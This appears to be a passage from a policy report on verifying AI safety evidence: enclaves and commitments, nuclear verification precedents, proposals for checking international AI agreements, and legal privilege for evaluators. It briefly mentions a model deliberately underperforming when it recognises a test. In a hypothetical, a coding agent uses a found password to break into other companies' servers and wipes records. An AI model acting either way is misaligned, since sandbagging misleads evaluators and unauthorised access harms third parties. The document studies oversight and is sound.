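Sampling is also much less likely to catch rare falsehoods. If only 0.1% of the records are false, the chance of finding one falls to about 26%, and the evaluator would need to open about 3,000 records to get back to 95%. If the company has falsified only one record, that of its worst incident, an evaluator who opens 300 of 100,000 records has a 0.3% chance of finding it.

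A dishonest company could more easily leave out the bad records. If it removes 1,000 embarrassing records before committing to the remaining 99,000, all of which are genuine, the evaluator will find no false records even if it opens every one.

To find missing records, an evaluator needs a second source from which the company hasn't removed the same records. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had one, because they could trace the agents' messages to transcripts that OpenAI hadn't yet supplied. A company could also number its records and publish a new commitment every hour so that later deletions would leave gaps, though this wouldn't reveal an incident that nobody recorded.

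Commitments can also make it faster to check a model's calculations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which a company commits to every intermediate value in a calculation, then reveals only a small part of them. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof using zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system. But the method gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof, and the company has to reveal some of the weights.

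### A good result for the wrong test or the wrong model

An enclave runs a test as written, whether or not the test is any good. The 500 multiple-choice questions might show that a model can't recall laboratory facts but miss its ability to help someone whose experiment has failed. A model could also score 130 by recognising the test and guessing on purpose, and the chip's signature can't rule that out.

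Keeping the questions secret makes a poor test harder to notice. To address this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a separate body could accredit evaluators, so that someone competent has reviewed their methods. Secrecy also deprives the evaluator of the company's help. After METR's predecessor tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic said that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. For a first attempt at a new kind of test, cooperation may be more useful than secrecy.

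Users also need a way to check that they are using the model that passed. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the company also serve the model from an enclave, so that a user's software can compare the model's fingerprint with the one in the public log before sending a prompt. If the model then gives a harmful answer, the user can show a regulator that the answer came from a model that had passed the test.

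FlashProve is another way to check. A company could prove only one in a thousand replies, chosen at random after they had gone out, which would add roughly 7–9% to its computing bill. It would first have to serve the whole-number version of its model, which no major developer has announced plans to do. The public wouldn't learn from either method which models a company uses internally.

A model's weights are also only part of the product. When Anthropic ran contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters, for example, the model's fingerprint would not have changed. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system or company by one component. A company could reduce this problem by including its filters, instructions and settings in the fingerprint along with the weights, and publishing a new fingerprint whenever any of them changed. Outsiders would not learn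 what had changed, but would know that an old test result might no longer apply.

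## Evidence between rival states, from nuclear precedents to AI proposals

When a company and an evaluator disagree about a test, they can change the contract, bring in someone else or go to court. Rival governments have no court that both will reliably obey, and each has to assume that the other can pay skilled people to cheat. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with nuclear weapons, and some proposals for checking AI agreements between states borrow from methods that they and others tried.

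### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

In August 1985, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped his country's nuclear tests and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that the offer was propaganda and that nobody could verify it. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, thought seismometers around each country's test site could provide the verification. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), Cochran describes drafting identical letters to the two leaders and showing them to a young diplomat at the Soviet embassy. The diplomat insisted that the letters also urge Reagan to join the moratorium, which ruined the idea, so Cochran went through scientists instead.

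Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Gorbachev, had been considering a similar idea. Cochran made the proposal at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, and the NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement six days later. It provided for three jointly run stations near the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan and three near the American site in Nevada.

Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that Velikhov had said scientists would need nobody's permission for such a project. In practice, he got the government's approval before signing. On 9 July, the day the American team set up its first station, the Communist Party's leaders endorsed the project in *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (CPSU Central Committee, 1986). They instructed the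 foreign ministry to tell the Americans that the Soviet government supported the scientists, and instructed the propaganda department to arrange publicity. The channel was therefore private only on the American side. It let the Soviet government look open without first reaching a deal with Reagan, and officials could have blamed the scientists if the project had gone badly.

The three Soviet stations stood between 100 and 200 km from the test site. In *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987) explain that the teams first measured background noise in the ground, which limits how small an explosion a station can detect. The teams also recorded earthquakes to learn how different seismic waves travel through the region. For the permanent stations, they drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep to keep their most sensitive instruments away from surface noise. NRDC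 predicted in its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) that the finished stations would detect explosions of only a few tons at the test site.

The stations also recorded American tests in Nevada, which helped with an old dispute. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. But seismic waves lose less energy under Kazakhstan than under Nevada, so a Soviet test looks bigger from far away than an American test of the same size. Small errors in seismic magnitude matter because the scale is logarithmic. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, a typical figure, overestimating it by 0.3 would make a 100-kiloton test look like one of about 250 kilotons.

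Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, go further and say the American accusation was wrong. None of them is neutral, since Cochran ran the project and Amramina and Pilipenko belong to the institute that was its Soviet partner. But the physical argument doesn't depend on their good faith, because any seismologist can check how waves travel between the two sites.

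### Who could switch the stations off

In February 1987, the Soviet Union prepared to resume testing and ordered the Americans to turn off their equipment. Cochran had asked Gorbachev to let them keep recording, but the Soviets refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. From then on, a military official flew to each station a few days before a test to oversee the sealing of the instruments, and an official returned the day after so that the scientists could restart them. The American team struggled to reach the remote stations, which were off for about half of the first two months.

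According to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987), the Soviets justified turning off the monitors during weapons tests by saying the project was meant to show that scientists could verify a ban, not to measure the size of actual tests. The NRDC had accepted in a memorandum that recording weapons tests was unnecessary. The Soviet argument has some logic, because under a ban any nuclear explosion would be a violation, whatever its size. But a real ban couldn't allow such shutdowns, since a host that can turn off the monitors can also test while they are off. One benefit of the shutdowns was that the Soviet Union, which had never announced its tests, had to give an American environmental group advance notice of each one.

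The American government was also obstructive. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada stations only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American method for measuring yield with a cable buried near the bomb. The Soviet government refused because it thought CORRTEX was irrelevant to a ban. Its scientists therefore got seven-day visas and had to choose the Nevada sites from California, using slides, rock samples and maps. A private channel still needed export licences and visas, so both governments kept a veto over it.

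The Soviets placed fewer restrictions on stations farther from the test site. In June 1987, the two sides agreed to set up five stations more than 1,000 km away, which would be allowed to record Soviet weapons tests. That September, the Soviets set off three chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons near the site to mimic the seismic signal of a one-kiloton nuclear bomb muffled by a large cavern, the method a cheat would probably use. The stations picked up all three clearly. By luck, the first signals from an earthquake near New Zealand arrived just before those from one explosion, and the scientists could easily tell the two apart.

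The project's effect on policy is harder to measure. In August 1986, the US House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests for a year, and von Hippel and colleagues credit the Soviet display of openness. The teams hadn't yet installed the permanent instruments and there was little data to judge, so Congress was probably responding to the access itself. The measure didn't survive negotiations with the Senate. Congress did force a halt in 1992, and negotiators finished a treaty banning all tests in 1996, though it has never entered into force. By then the Cold War had ended, which surely mattered more than the project's three seismic stations. Physics Today claimed only that the project had shown monitoring inside each country to be politically possible, which seems right.

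### Inspecting Taiwan without recognising it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors work in Taiwan, even though Taiwan isn't a member and the agency treats the government in Beijing as the government of China.

The United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear equipment under a 1955 agreement that let it inspect how Taiwan used the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now carries out these inspections under a three-way agreement signed on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing. IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) shows how the arrangement works.

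If an American company ships reactor fuel to Taiwan, the United States and Taiwan jointly notify the agency, which has 30 days to add the fuel to an inventory or explain that it can't safeguard it. The reactor that uses the fuel and any plutonium it produces also go on the inventory. The agency can inspect everything on the inventory, and meanwhile the United States suspends its own right to inspect those items. If the agency becomes unable to do its job, the items drop off the inventory automatically, the United States regains its right to inspect them, and the agency may pass on what it knows about them.

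An inspector under this system has to check whether the fuel is at the location listed in the inventory, which can be done without deciding whether Taiwan is a state.

The wording has become more careful over time. The United States stopped recognising the government in Taipei in 1979, but an American law kept their nuclear cooperation agreement in force. When the two sides renewed their cooperation in 2013, two nominally unofficial bodies signed for them, and the text refers to "the authorities" that each body represents. The new agreement requires safeguards on all of Taiwan's nuclear activities, whoever supplied the material. It also lets American officials inspect American-supplied items if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ever stops doing so. Taiwan accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection measures in 1998 through an exchange of letters, according to its Nuclear Safety Commission's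 *IAEA* page. The White House told Congress in January 2014 that the IAEA had repeatedly found all of Taiwan's nuclear material to be in peaceful use.

Unlike in a deniable channel, the agency is the one avoiding an admission, and Taiwan would welcome one. Taiwan also has strong reasons to cooperate, because it has relied on imported fuel and the United States can demand the return of whatever it supplied if Taiwan breaks the rules. No one has such leverage over both the United States and China, so the Taiwanese model would probably suit a country that buys American AI chips better than a rival that makes its own.

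### A secret measurement reduced to a yes or no

Inspectors can count fuel rods without learning much that is secret, but it is harder to inspect warheads without exposing secrets. On 5 July 1989, Soviet and American physicists measured the radiation from a nuclear-armed cruise missile on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. A Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up the warhead's neutrons from as far as 70 metres away, and detectors on the ship recorded the energies of its gamma rays. Measurements like these can show that a warhead is present, but very precise ones can also reveal how it is made.

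The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to deal with this in the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996. The two countries had plutonium they no longer needed for weapons and wanted the agency to be able to confirm that it stayed out of them. Some of it was still in warhead parts, and measuring these could reveal weapon secrets to the agency's inspectors, who come from many countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help others build bombs. Engineers therefore designed an *information barrier*, a sealed system that takes the secret measurement, compares it with agreed limits and shows only whether the object passed.

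Suppose Russia presents a closed container, and the parties have agreed on three conditions: it must contain plutonium, the plutonium must be weapons-grade, and there must be at least 2 kg of it. One detector measures the energies of the gamma rays, which show the proportions of the different plutonium isotopes. It measures 6% plutonium-240 and 94% plutonium-239, a ratio of about 0.064. This is below the agreed limit of 0.1 for weapons-grade material, so the container passes this test. A second detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases neutrons in small bursts, which the computer uses to estimate how much plutonium-240 is there, say 240 grams. Since that is 6% of the total, the container holds 240 ÷ 0.06 = 4,000 grams of plutonium, or 4 kg.

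The inspector sees three green lights and learns that the container holds at least 2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, but not that it holds 4 kg or what the exact mixture is.

Both sides have to trust the device. Russia would worry that a hidden transmitter or memory chip could leak the measurements, and the inspectors would worry that a hidden switch could turn on the green lights for an empty box. If the inspectors take the device home to look for a switch, they may find Russia's secrets in it, but if Russia keeps it, Russia can tamper with it before the next visit.

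Engineers have partial answers to this. They can use simple electronics that both sides have examined, and test the device on objects with known contents, including some that should fail. They can also build several identical copies, for example ten, and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart. The second copy has never measured a warhead, so it holds no secrets. If Russia has rigged all ten, the inspectors should find the tampering, and if it has rigged only one, they have a one-in-ten chance of using that copy for the measurement.

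Even a trustworthy positive result doesn't show that the plutonium came from a warhead, because any 4 kg lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass this test. The three parties ended the initiative in 2002 without bringing the system into regular use. The engineering had advanced further than the politics, and a good detector won't persuade a government that has lost interest in being inspected.

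The secure enclaves that evaluators have tried on AI models have the same problem of trust, and it is harder to solve because a modern AI chip is hardly simple enough for both sides to take apart and understand, as a warhead detector can be.

### Six layers for an AI agreement

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large AI projects (those using thousands of AI chips for months). One rule might require a company to test a new model for its ability to help build weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. An inspecting state would have to check what the other side declares, including which model it trained and how the model did on the tests. It would also have to make sure there are no secret projects in known or hidden data centres.

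They propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle be sufficient on its own if fully developed, so the others could still work if one failed.

| Layer | Where the check takes place | What states would have to trust | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Inside the chip, which keeps traces of its work for confidential analysis | The chip's design and supplier | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
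| Network taps | On the connections between chips | Devices that both sides have examined | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Beside the chips, for example on the power supply | The sensors, and a secure cluster that repeats some of the work | Unsolved technical problems; someone has to make and install the sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Among staff, who report violations in confidence | The protection offered to staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
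| Interviews | Among staff, whom inspectors question | The inspectors' ability to spot lies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Wherever a state's own spies can reach | Its own agencies | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The network tap most closely resembles the information barrier. Both states would examine the device, which would copy the data that chips exchange. A confidential analysis would then compare that data with the declared work. The sensors rely on a different shared device, a small cluster of computers that both sides can guard. It would rerun parts of the declared work to check whether the results match. Interviews most closely resemble an ordinary supervised inspection. Intelligence work needs no intermediary, which is also why it does little to convince anyone else.

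Baker and colleagues think states could start using the three staff-based layers with relatively little preparation, because those layers need no new technology. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Many of the devices don't exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a determined opponent. The paper lists dozens of open problems and gives a plausible approach to each, which is encouraging but still far from a working system.

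The combined chance of detection depends heavily on whether the layers are "largely independent", as claimed. If each of the three staff-based layers had an independent 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But if only 15 people know about a secret project, all of them well paid and closely watched, then the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the spies all depend on the same 15 people, and the true figure could be much closer to 30%. Because a power meter's readings don't depend on anyone's loyalty, even a mediocre technical layer would add more than a fourth way of getting people to talk.

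The paper also warns that verification can do harm, for example by leaking secrets or by giving one government too much power over another's computers. It suggests requiring several parties to approve before anyone uses a monitoring device to enforce rules. Otherwise, a state might reasonably fear that a rival could use an inspection device to shut down the state's computers.

### Inspectors, cameras and chip-hours

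Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, place more emphasis on physical access. They mainly argue that inspectors can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. They consider three tasks: finding the AI chips, checking that nobody is using known chips for a forbidden training run, and confirming that model tests are genuine.

Finding the chips is the easiest part to start now. International inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leaves. In a high-tech version, each chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and its reply times would show roughly where it is, since signals take longer to travel farther. The chip would have to protect its secret key, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart would track chips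 from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect.

The second task is mostly accounting. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares what the chips were doing, and inspectors confirm 7 million of those hours, partly by rerunning samples in a data centre that both states trust. That leaves 200,000 chip-hours unexplained. If a forbidden training run needs 5 million, this data centre can't have done it alone. But 30 data centres with the same gap would have 6 million unexplained chip-hours between them, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

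They also describe a simpler physical restriction. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The outside connection would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. This would need physical access and monitoring but no access to anyone's code, and it could probably use slightly modified existing equipment. It is one of the more attractive ideas in the report because a state could accept it without showing a rival what its models do.

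The two states would run a test in a secure enclave to make sure that it is genuine. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state. Google's 2026 pilot between friendly parties doesn't remove that doubt.

They think states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to very soon, given a lot of political will, although the vast majority of the methods in the report need years of research first. Verification in the early years would therefore depend mostly on inspectors, and a government would have to let foreigners walk around its most valuable data centres. In the 1980s, that kind of access caused political friction even when it went well. American visitors to a disputed Soviet radar in 1987 called it "shoddy", and Physics Today reported that the Soviet scientists who had helped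 to open it up were quite annoyed.

### What the United States and China have exchanged

Public contacts between the two countries on AI safety have produced agreement on principles. In July 2025, researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, including Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Shanghai and called for limits on AI behaviour that states could verify. The meeting was unofficial, somewhat like the workshops that led to the seismic project, but its public result was a statement, with no agreement to install measuring devices in data centres.

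Official statements have been more general. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among possible areas of cooperation. Neither statement required either country to show the other any records or test results. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is worth having, but it would be extremely hard for an outsider to check.

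The United States got evidence about Chinese models in 2025 without going through any channel. That September, CAISI, the American government's testing institute, published an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without asking. It found the models much more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The finding may be sound, but a Chinese official could easily dismiss it because CAISI belongs to the department that restricts sales of AI chips to China. A test designed jointly by American and Chinese institutes would be more persuasive. Testing without a company's cooperation also works only for models that the company has chosen to release.

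Singapore's October 2026 proposal for an international pilot on incident reports could be a more modest place to start. If both countries joined, they could exchange descriptions of AI failures without opening a data centre to outsiders.

### Physical traces

The comparison with nuclear weapons is most convincing for hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that training the largest models takes huge, expensive facilities, and estimates that a very large training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. The supply chain is also narrow. Many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies each, whereas the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield admits the comparison would be much weaker if developers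 learned to train powerful models with less computing power or across many sites.

The comparison with nuclear testing is much less convincing for what happens inside the chips. An underground explosion shakes the ground whatever the host writes in its records. The Soviet shutdowns therefore did limited damage, because distant stations in other countries could still detect a large test. A busy data centre uses electricity and gives off heat, but it may do so equally whether it is training a dangerous model or an ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to distinguish such activities by power use alone if a state was trying to hide the difference.

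Making plutonium also leaves physical evidence. Neutrons slowly change the trace elements in a reactor's graphite, and von Hippel and colleagues describe how scientists can use these changes to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has ever made, even if its owner has falsified the records. For AI, an inspector could multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran to get an upper limit on the computing a country has done. But chips have no known equivalent of the graphite that would show years later which models they trained. Someone can also copy a model's weights without changing the original, whereas stealing plutonium leaves less in the vault. An inventory like Taiwan's could therefore track chips but not models.

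Safety tests leave even less evidence behind. Suppose a laboratory spends an afternoon using eight chips to test whether its new model can help design a virus. The result is alarming, so the laboratory deletes it and reports nothing. A system built to detect thousands of chips running for months would miss this test. A rival state would do better to use the large traces left by training to establish which models exist, then insist on new tests of those models under joint supervision, than to rely on the laboratory's old tests.

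States could also follow the example of the chemical explosions of September 1987, which let scientists test their instruments on a known event before any treaty depended on them. One country could set aside a few hundred chips and run a mixture of ordinary jobs and disguised training runs on public models, while the other tried to identify the disguised runs using network taps and power meters. Baker and colleagues recommend pilots and attempts to defeat the proposed systems, and this exercise would combine the two. Neither side would have to reveal a real model, and if the disguised runs went undetected, the inspectors would find out before they relied on the equipment for anything important.

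## Legal protection for evidence given in confidence

Rival governments worry about how an adversary will use the evidence they share, but an American company also has to worry about its own country's courts. If it shows an evaluator a document about a risk and the harm later occurs, the injured people can ask a judge to order the company or the evaluator to hand it over.

A company that shares a document with an evaluator can lose its legal privilege over it. Sharing also creates new records, such as the evaluator's notes, and makes it harder for the company to deny that it knew about the risk the document describes. More companies will soon have to consider these consequences. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

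### One memo, from the company to the courtroom

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that writes software. In six of 200 test runs, the agent found a password in a file and used it to log in to another company's server. In a memo to the developer's lawyer, a safety engineer describes the problem, asks who would be liable, and recommends delaying the release by a month so a filter can be added. The developer releases the agent on time and later shows the memo to an outside evaluator under a nondisclosure agreement. The agent then breaks into a payroll company's server and wipes its records, and the payroll company sues.

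Before the developer shared the memo, attorney-client privilege probably protected it. Privilege lets people keep confidential requests for legal advice out of court so that they will be frank with their lawyers. It covers the request but not the facts in it, so the payroll company could still demand the test logs and question the engineer under oath. If the engineer had sent the memo to a manager instead of a lawyer, privilege would probably not have covered it. Most safety evidence, such as transcripts and test scores, is probably not privileged even before it is shared.

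Showing the memo to the evaluator probably ended its attorney-client privilege. Courts have generally held that a client who voluntarily discloses a privileged communication to one outsider gives up the privilege against everyone, according to Mondaq's *US Ninth Circuit Rejects Selective Waiver of the Attorney Client Privilege*. The nondisclosure agreement doesn't help much, because it binds only the evaluator, not the court. This is probably one reason Anthropic keeps privileged material from METR's embedded staff.

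The developer's lawyers could themselves have hired the evaluator to help them give legal advice, which can keep a consultant's work within the privilege. OpenAI described CrowdStrike's role after the Hugging Face incident in similar terms. But an evaluator who works for the developer's lawyers isn't much of an independent check, since the developer decides whether anyone else sees the findings.

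Before a trial, each side can demand relevant records from the other and from third parties. The payroll company could subpoena the evaluator's copy of the memo, interview notes and drafts. The notes might be more damaging than the memo, because a good evaluator writes down its doubts plainly. A judge can limit who reads these records, for example to the lawyers in the case, so handing them over doesn't always make them public.

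The memo would help the payroll company prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A classic American test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the cost of a precaution with the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose the month's delay would have cost $2 million, and there was a 5% chance that the agent would do $100 million of damage without the filter. The expected damage was $5 million, more than the cost of the delay, so the developer should have waited. Courts rarely calculate this precisely, but the memo shows that the developer knew about both the risk and the remedy. It could also support punitive damages, which courts can impose on a defendant that consciously ignored a danger.

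A developer that never ran the tests could still be held liable, because a court can ask what it should have known. But proving what a company would have found is much harder than presenting its actual results, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to write fewer memos, or even to run fewer tests.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces liability for responsible developers. That seems right for a developer that acts on its own warnings. If the developer here had waited for the filter, the memo would have been excellent evidence of its care. The records mainly endanger companies that write down a warning and then ignore it, and those are the companies whose evidence outsiders most need to see.

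### Selective waiver in the courts

The developer would risk less by showing the memo to a regulator if courts accepted *selective waiver*, the doctrine that a privileged document shown to one party stays protected from others.

The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit accepted the doctrine in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had hired a law firm to investigate whether the company had used a secret fund to bribe other firms' purchasing staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission demanded the law firm's report, and Diversified handed it over without contesting the demand. When an alleged victim of the bribery sued and asked for the report, the court held that Diversified had given up its privilege only against the Commission. The judges feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them.

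Most other appeals courts that have considered the question have disagreed. *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) arose from a long dispute over the rights to Superman. According to Willamette Law Online's *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), Marc Toberoff was a lawyer and business adviser to the heirs of Superman's creators, and one of his employees sent documents from the office to the heirs' opponent, DC Comics. Toberoff asked prosecutors to investigate and gave them the documents in response to a grand jury subpoena. The Ninth Circuit held that giving prosecutors the documents ended the privilege against everyone, including DC Comics.

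Neither the prosecutors' promise of confidentiality nor the subpoena preserved privilege in this case, which should worry an AI company. As Shimada, Bowen and Wang (2012) explain in *Ninth Circuit rejects 'selective waiver' of attorney-client privilege*, a party keeps its privilege if the government forces it to produce a document, but answering a subpoena can be voluntary. A company that unsuccessfully resists an order can probably still assert privilege against other people, but one that volunteers a memo to a testing institute such as CAISI probably can't, which puts the more cooperative company at a disadvantage.

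*Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) describes the Ninth Circuit's reasoning that privilege exists to encourage people to be frank with their lawyers, and that selective waiver does nothing to encourage this. The court also pointed out that Congress had been unwilling to create such a broad new privilege.

Supporters answer that the stricter rule discourages companies from cooperating with the government, according to Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Rejects “Selective Waiver” of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2012). They could add that injured people often lose nothing under selective waiver, because if the company never shared the memo, it would stay privileged and the regulator wouldn't see it either. This argument is good when the company shares only because of the protection. But companies also cooperate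 hoping to avoid prosecution or regulatory action, as JD Supra's *In re Pacific Pictures* notes. If a company would have shared the memo anyway, selective waiver takes evidence away from the people the company hurt.

All four companies in METR's pilot are headquartered in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. Injury claims usually come under state law, and states have their own privilege rules, so *Pacific Pictures* won't settle every case. But *Diversified* wouldn't help these companies much even if every court followed it, because it concerned a government agency and a court would have to extend its reasoning to cover a private evaluator such as METR.

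### The exceptions for banks and cybersecurity

Under an exception Congress made for banks, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged information to a federal banking agency, a state supervisor or a foreign banking authority as part of its supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. A bank can therefore show an examiner its lawyer's memo about a batch of bad loans without losing the right to withhold it from its shareholders' lawyers.

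The statute doesn't stop the supervisor from acting on the memo. It also gives no new protection to documents that were never privileged, and it doesn't cover private auditors. Anthropic compared METR's embedded team to bank examiners. A bank can safely show its examiners privileged documents, but Anthropic has no similar protection if it shows them to METR.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers sharing between companies as well as with the government. Among other protections, it provides an antitrust exemption, preserves privilege and requires confidential treatment of commercial information given to the government, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the Act exempts shared information from public records requests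 and limits liability related to sharing.

The law firm Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that targeted American telecoms networks. The firm advises companies that benefit from the Act, and those companies might have shared information about such a serious attack anyway. But the Act's protection plausibly made them share it sooner.

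The protection applies only to qualifying cybersecurity information that a company shares in the way the statute requires, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* points out. A developer's account to its competitors of how attackers tried to steal its models probably qualifies. The technical details of the payroll break-in might qualify too, but the engineer's advice to delay the release almost certainly wouldn't, and neither would a test showing that a model can help design a virus. The Act also protects only the sharing, not the original mistake, so the payroll company could still sue over the break-in.

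The Act lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, and Congress has kept renewing it with short extensions. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the Act's liability protections through 2035. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a longer renewal over free speech concerns.

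Industry groups told Congress that another lapse in the law would also endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse where companies and agencies find and patch software vulnerabilities. Information that a company shares before a lapse stays protected. But Congress renews the law for only a few months at a time, so it's hard to base a permanent channel for AI evidence on it.

### What AI laws keep confidential

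Several states now require AI developers to produce safety evidence. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*.

Under SB 53, California's public records law doesn't cover incident reports or developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally, though state officials may pass these documents to other parts of government. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

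These rules keep reports from the public but not necessarily out of court. The payroll company could still request the developer's copy of an incident report. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the banking rule, so a developer that attached its lawyer's memo to a report could lose the privilege. A careful developer would send the state the facts and leave out the legal advice. Regulators mostly need the facts, so this is probably fine as long as the developer doesn't label awkward facts as legal advice.

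No federal law gives AI developers the protection that banks have, and some federal proposals would instead require intermediaries to report what they learn. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft from Anthropic that would require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours. NASA makes a similar exception to confidentiality when an aviation report describes a crime or an accident. A promise of secrecy that covered a coming attack would be hard to defend, but an evaluator with this duty should expect companies to be more careful about what they say to it.

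### Verification in exchange for legal protection

An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a private body authorised by a government to check whether AI systems meet set safety outcomes. Fathom, the think tank that has done most to promote the idea, wants three parties to be separate: the company that builds a system, the body that tests it and the government that sets the standard.

Virginia ordered a formal study of the model in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. In Connecticut, the state sets the outcomes, independent experts check whether products meet them, and participating companies earn a mark of trust to show customers.

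Members of Congress have taken up the idea too. Under a bipartisan draft from June, CAISI would license IVOs to oversee the most advanced models. An IVO that found an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and participating states. Hashim and colleagues report that two later bills, the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, also rely on IVOs.

Companies may need more than a mark of trust to open their files. At a panel in February, Fathom's Shana Mansbach proposed giving verified companies a *rebuttable presumption* that they had met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). Mansbach also expected verification to help companies get insurance, since insurers were refusing to cover products that use AI.

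Suppose an IVO had verified the coding agent before its release. If the payroll company sued, the court would initially presume that the developer had taken due care. The payroll company could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the IVO had never tested the agent where it could access passwords, or that the developer had changed the agent since the test. It could also use the engineer's memo, which would probably be its best evidence.

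A plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption's effect depends on how much evidence the law requires to overturn it. If any reasonable contrary evidence is enough, the presumption would mainly end weak cases early. If the law requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, a developer could win a case that it would otherwise have narrowly lost.

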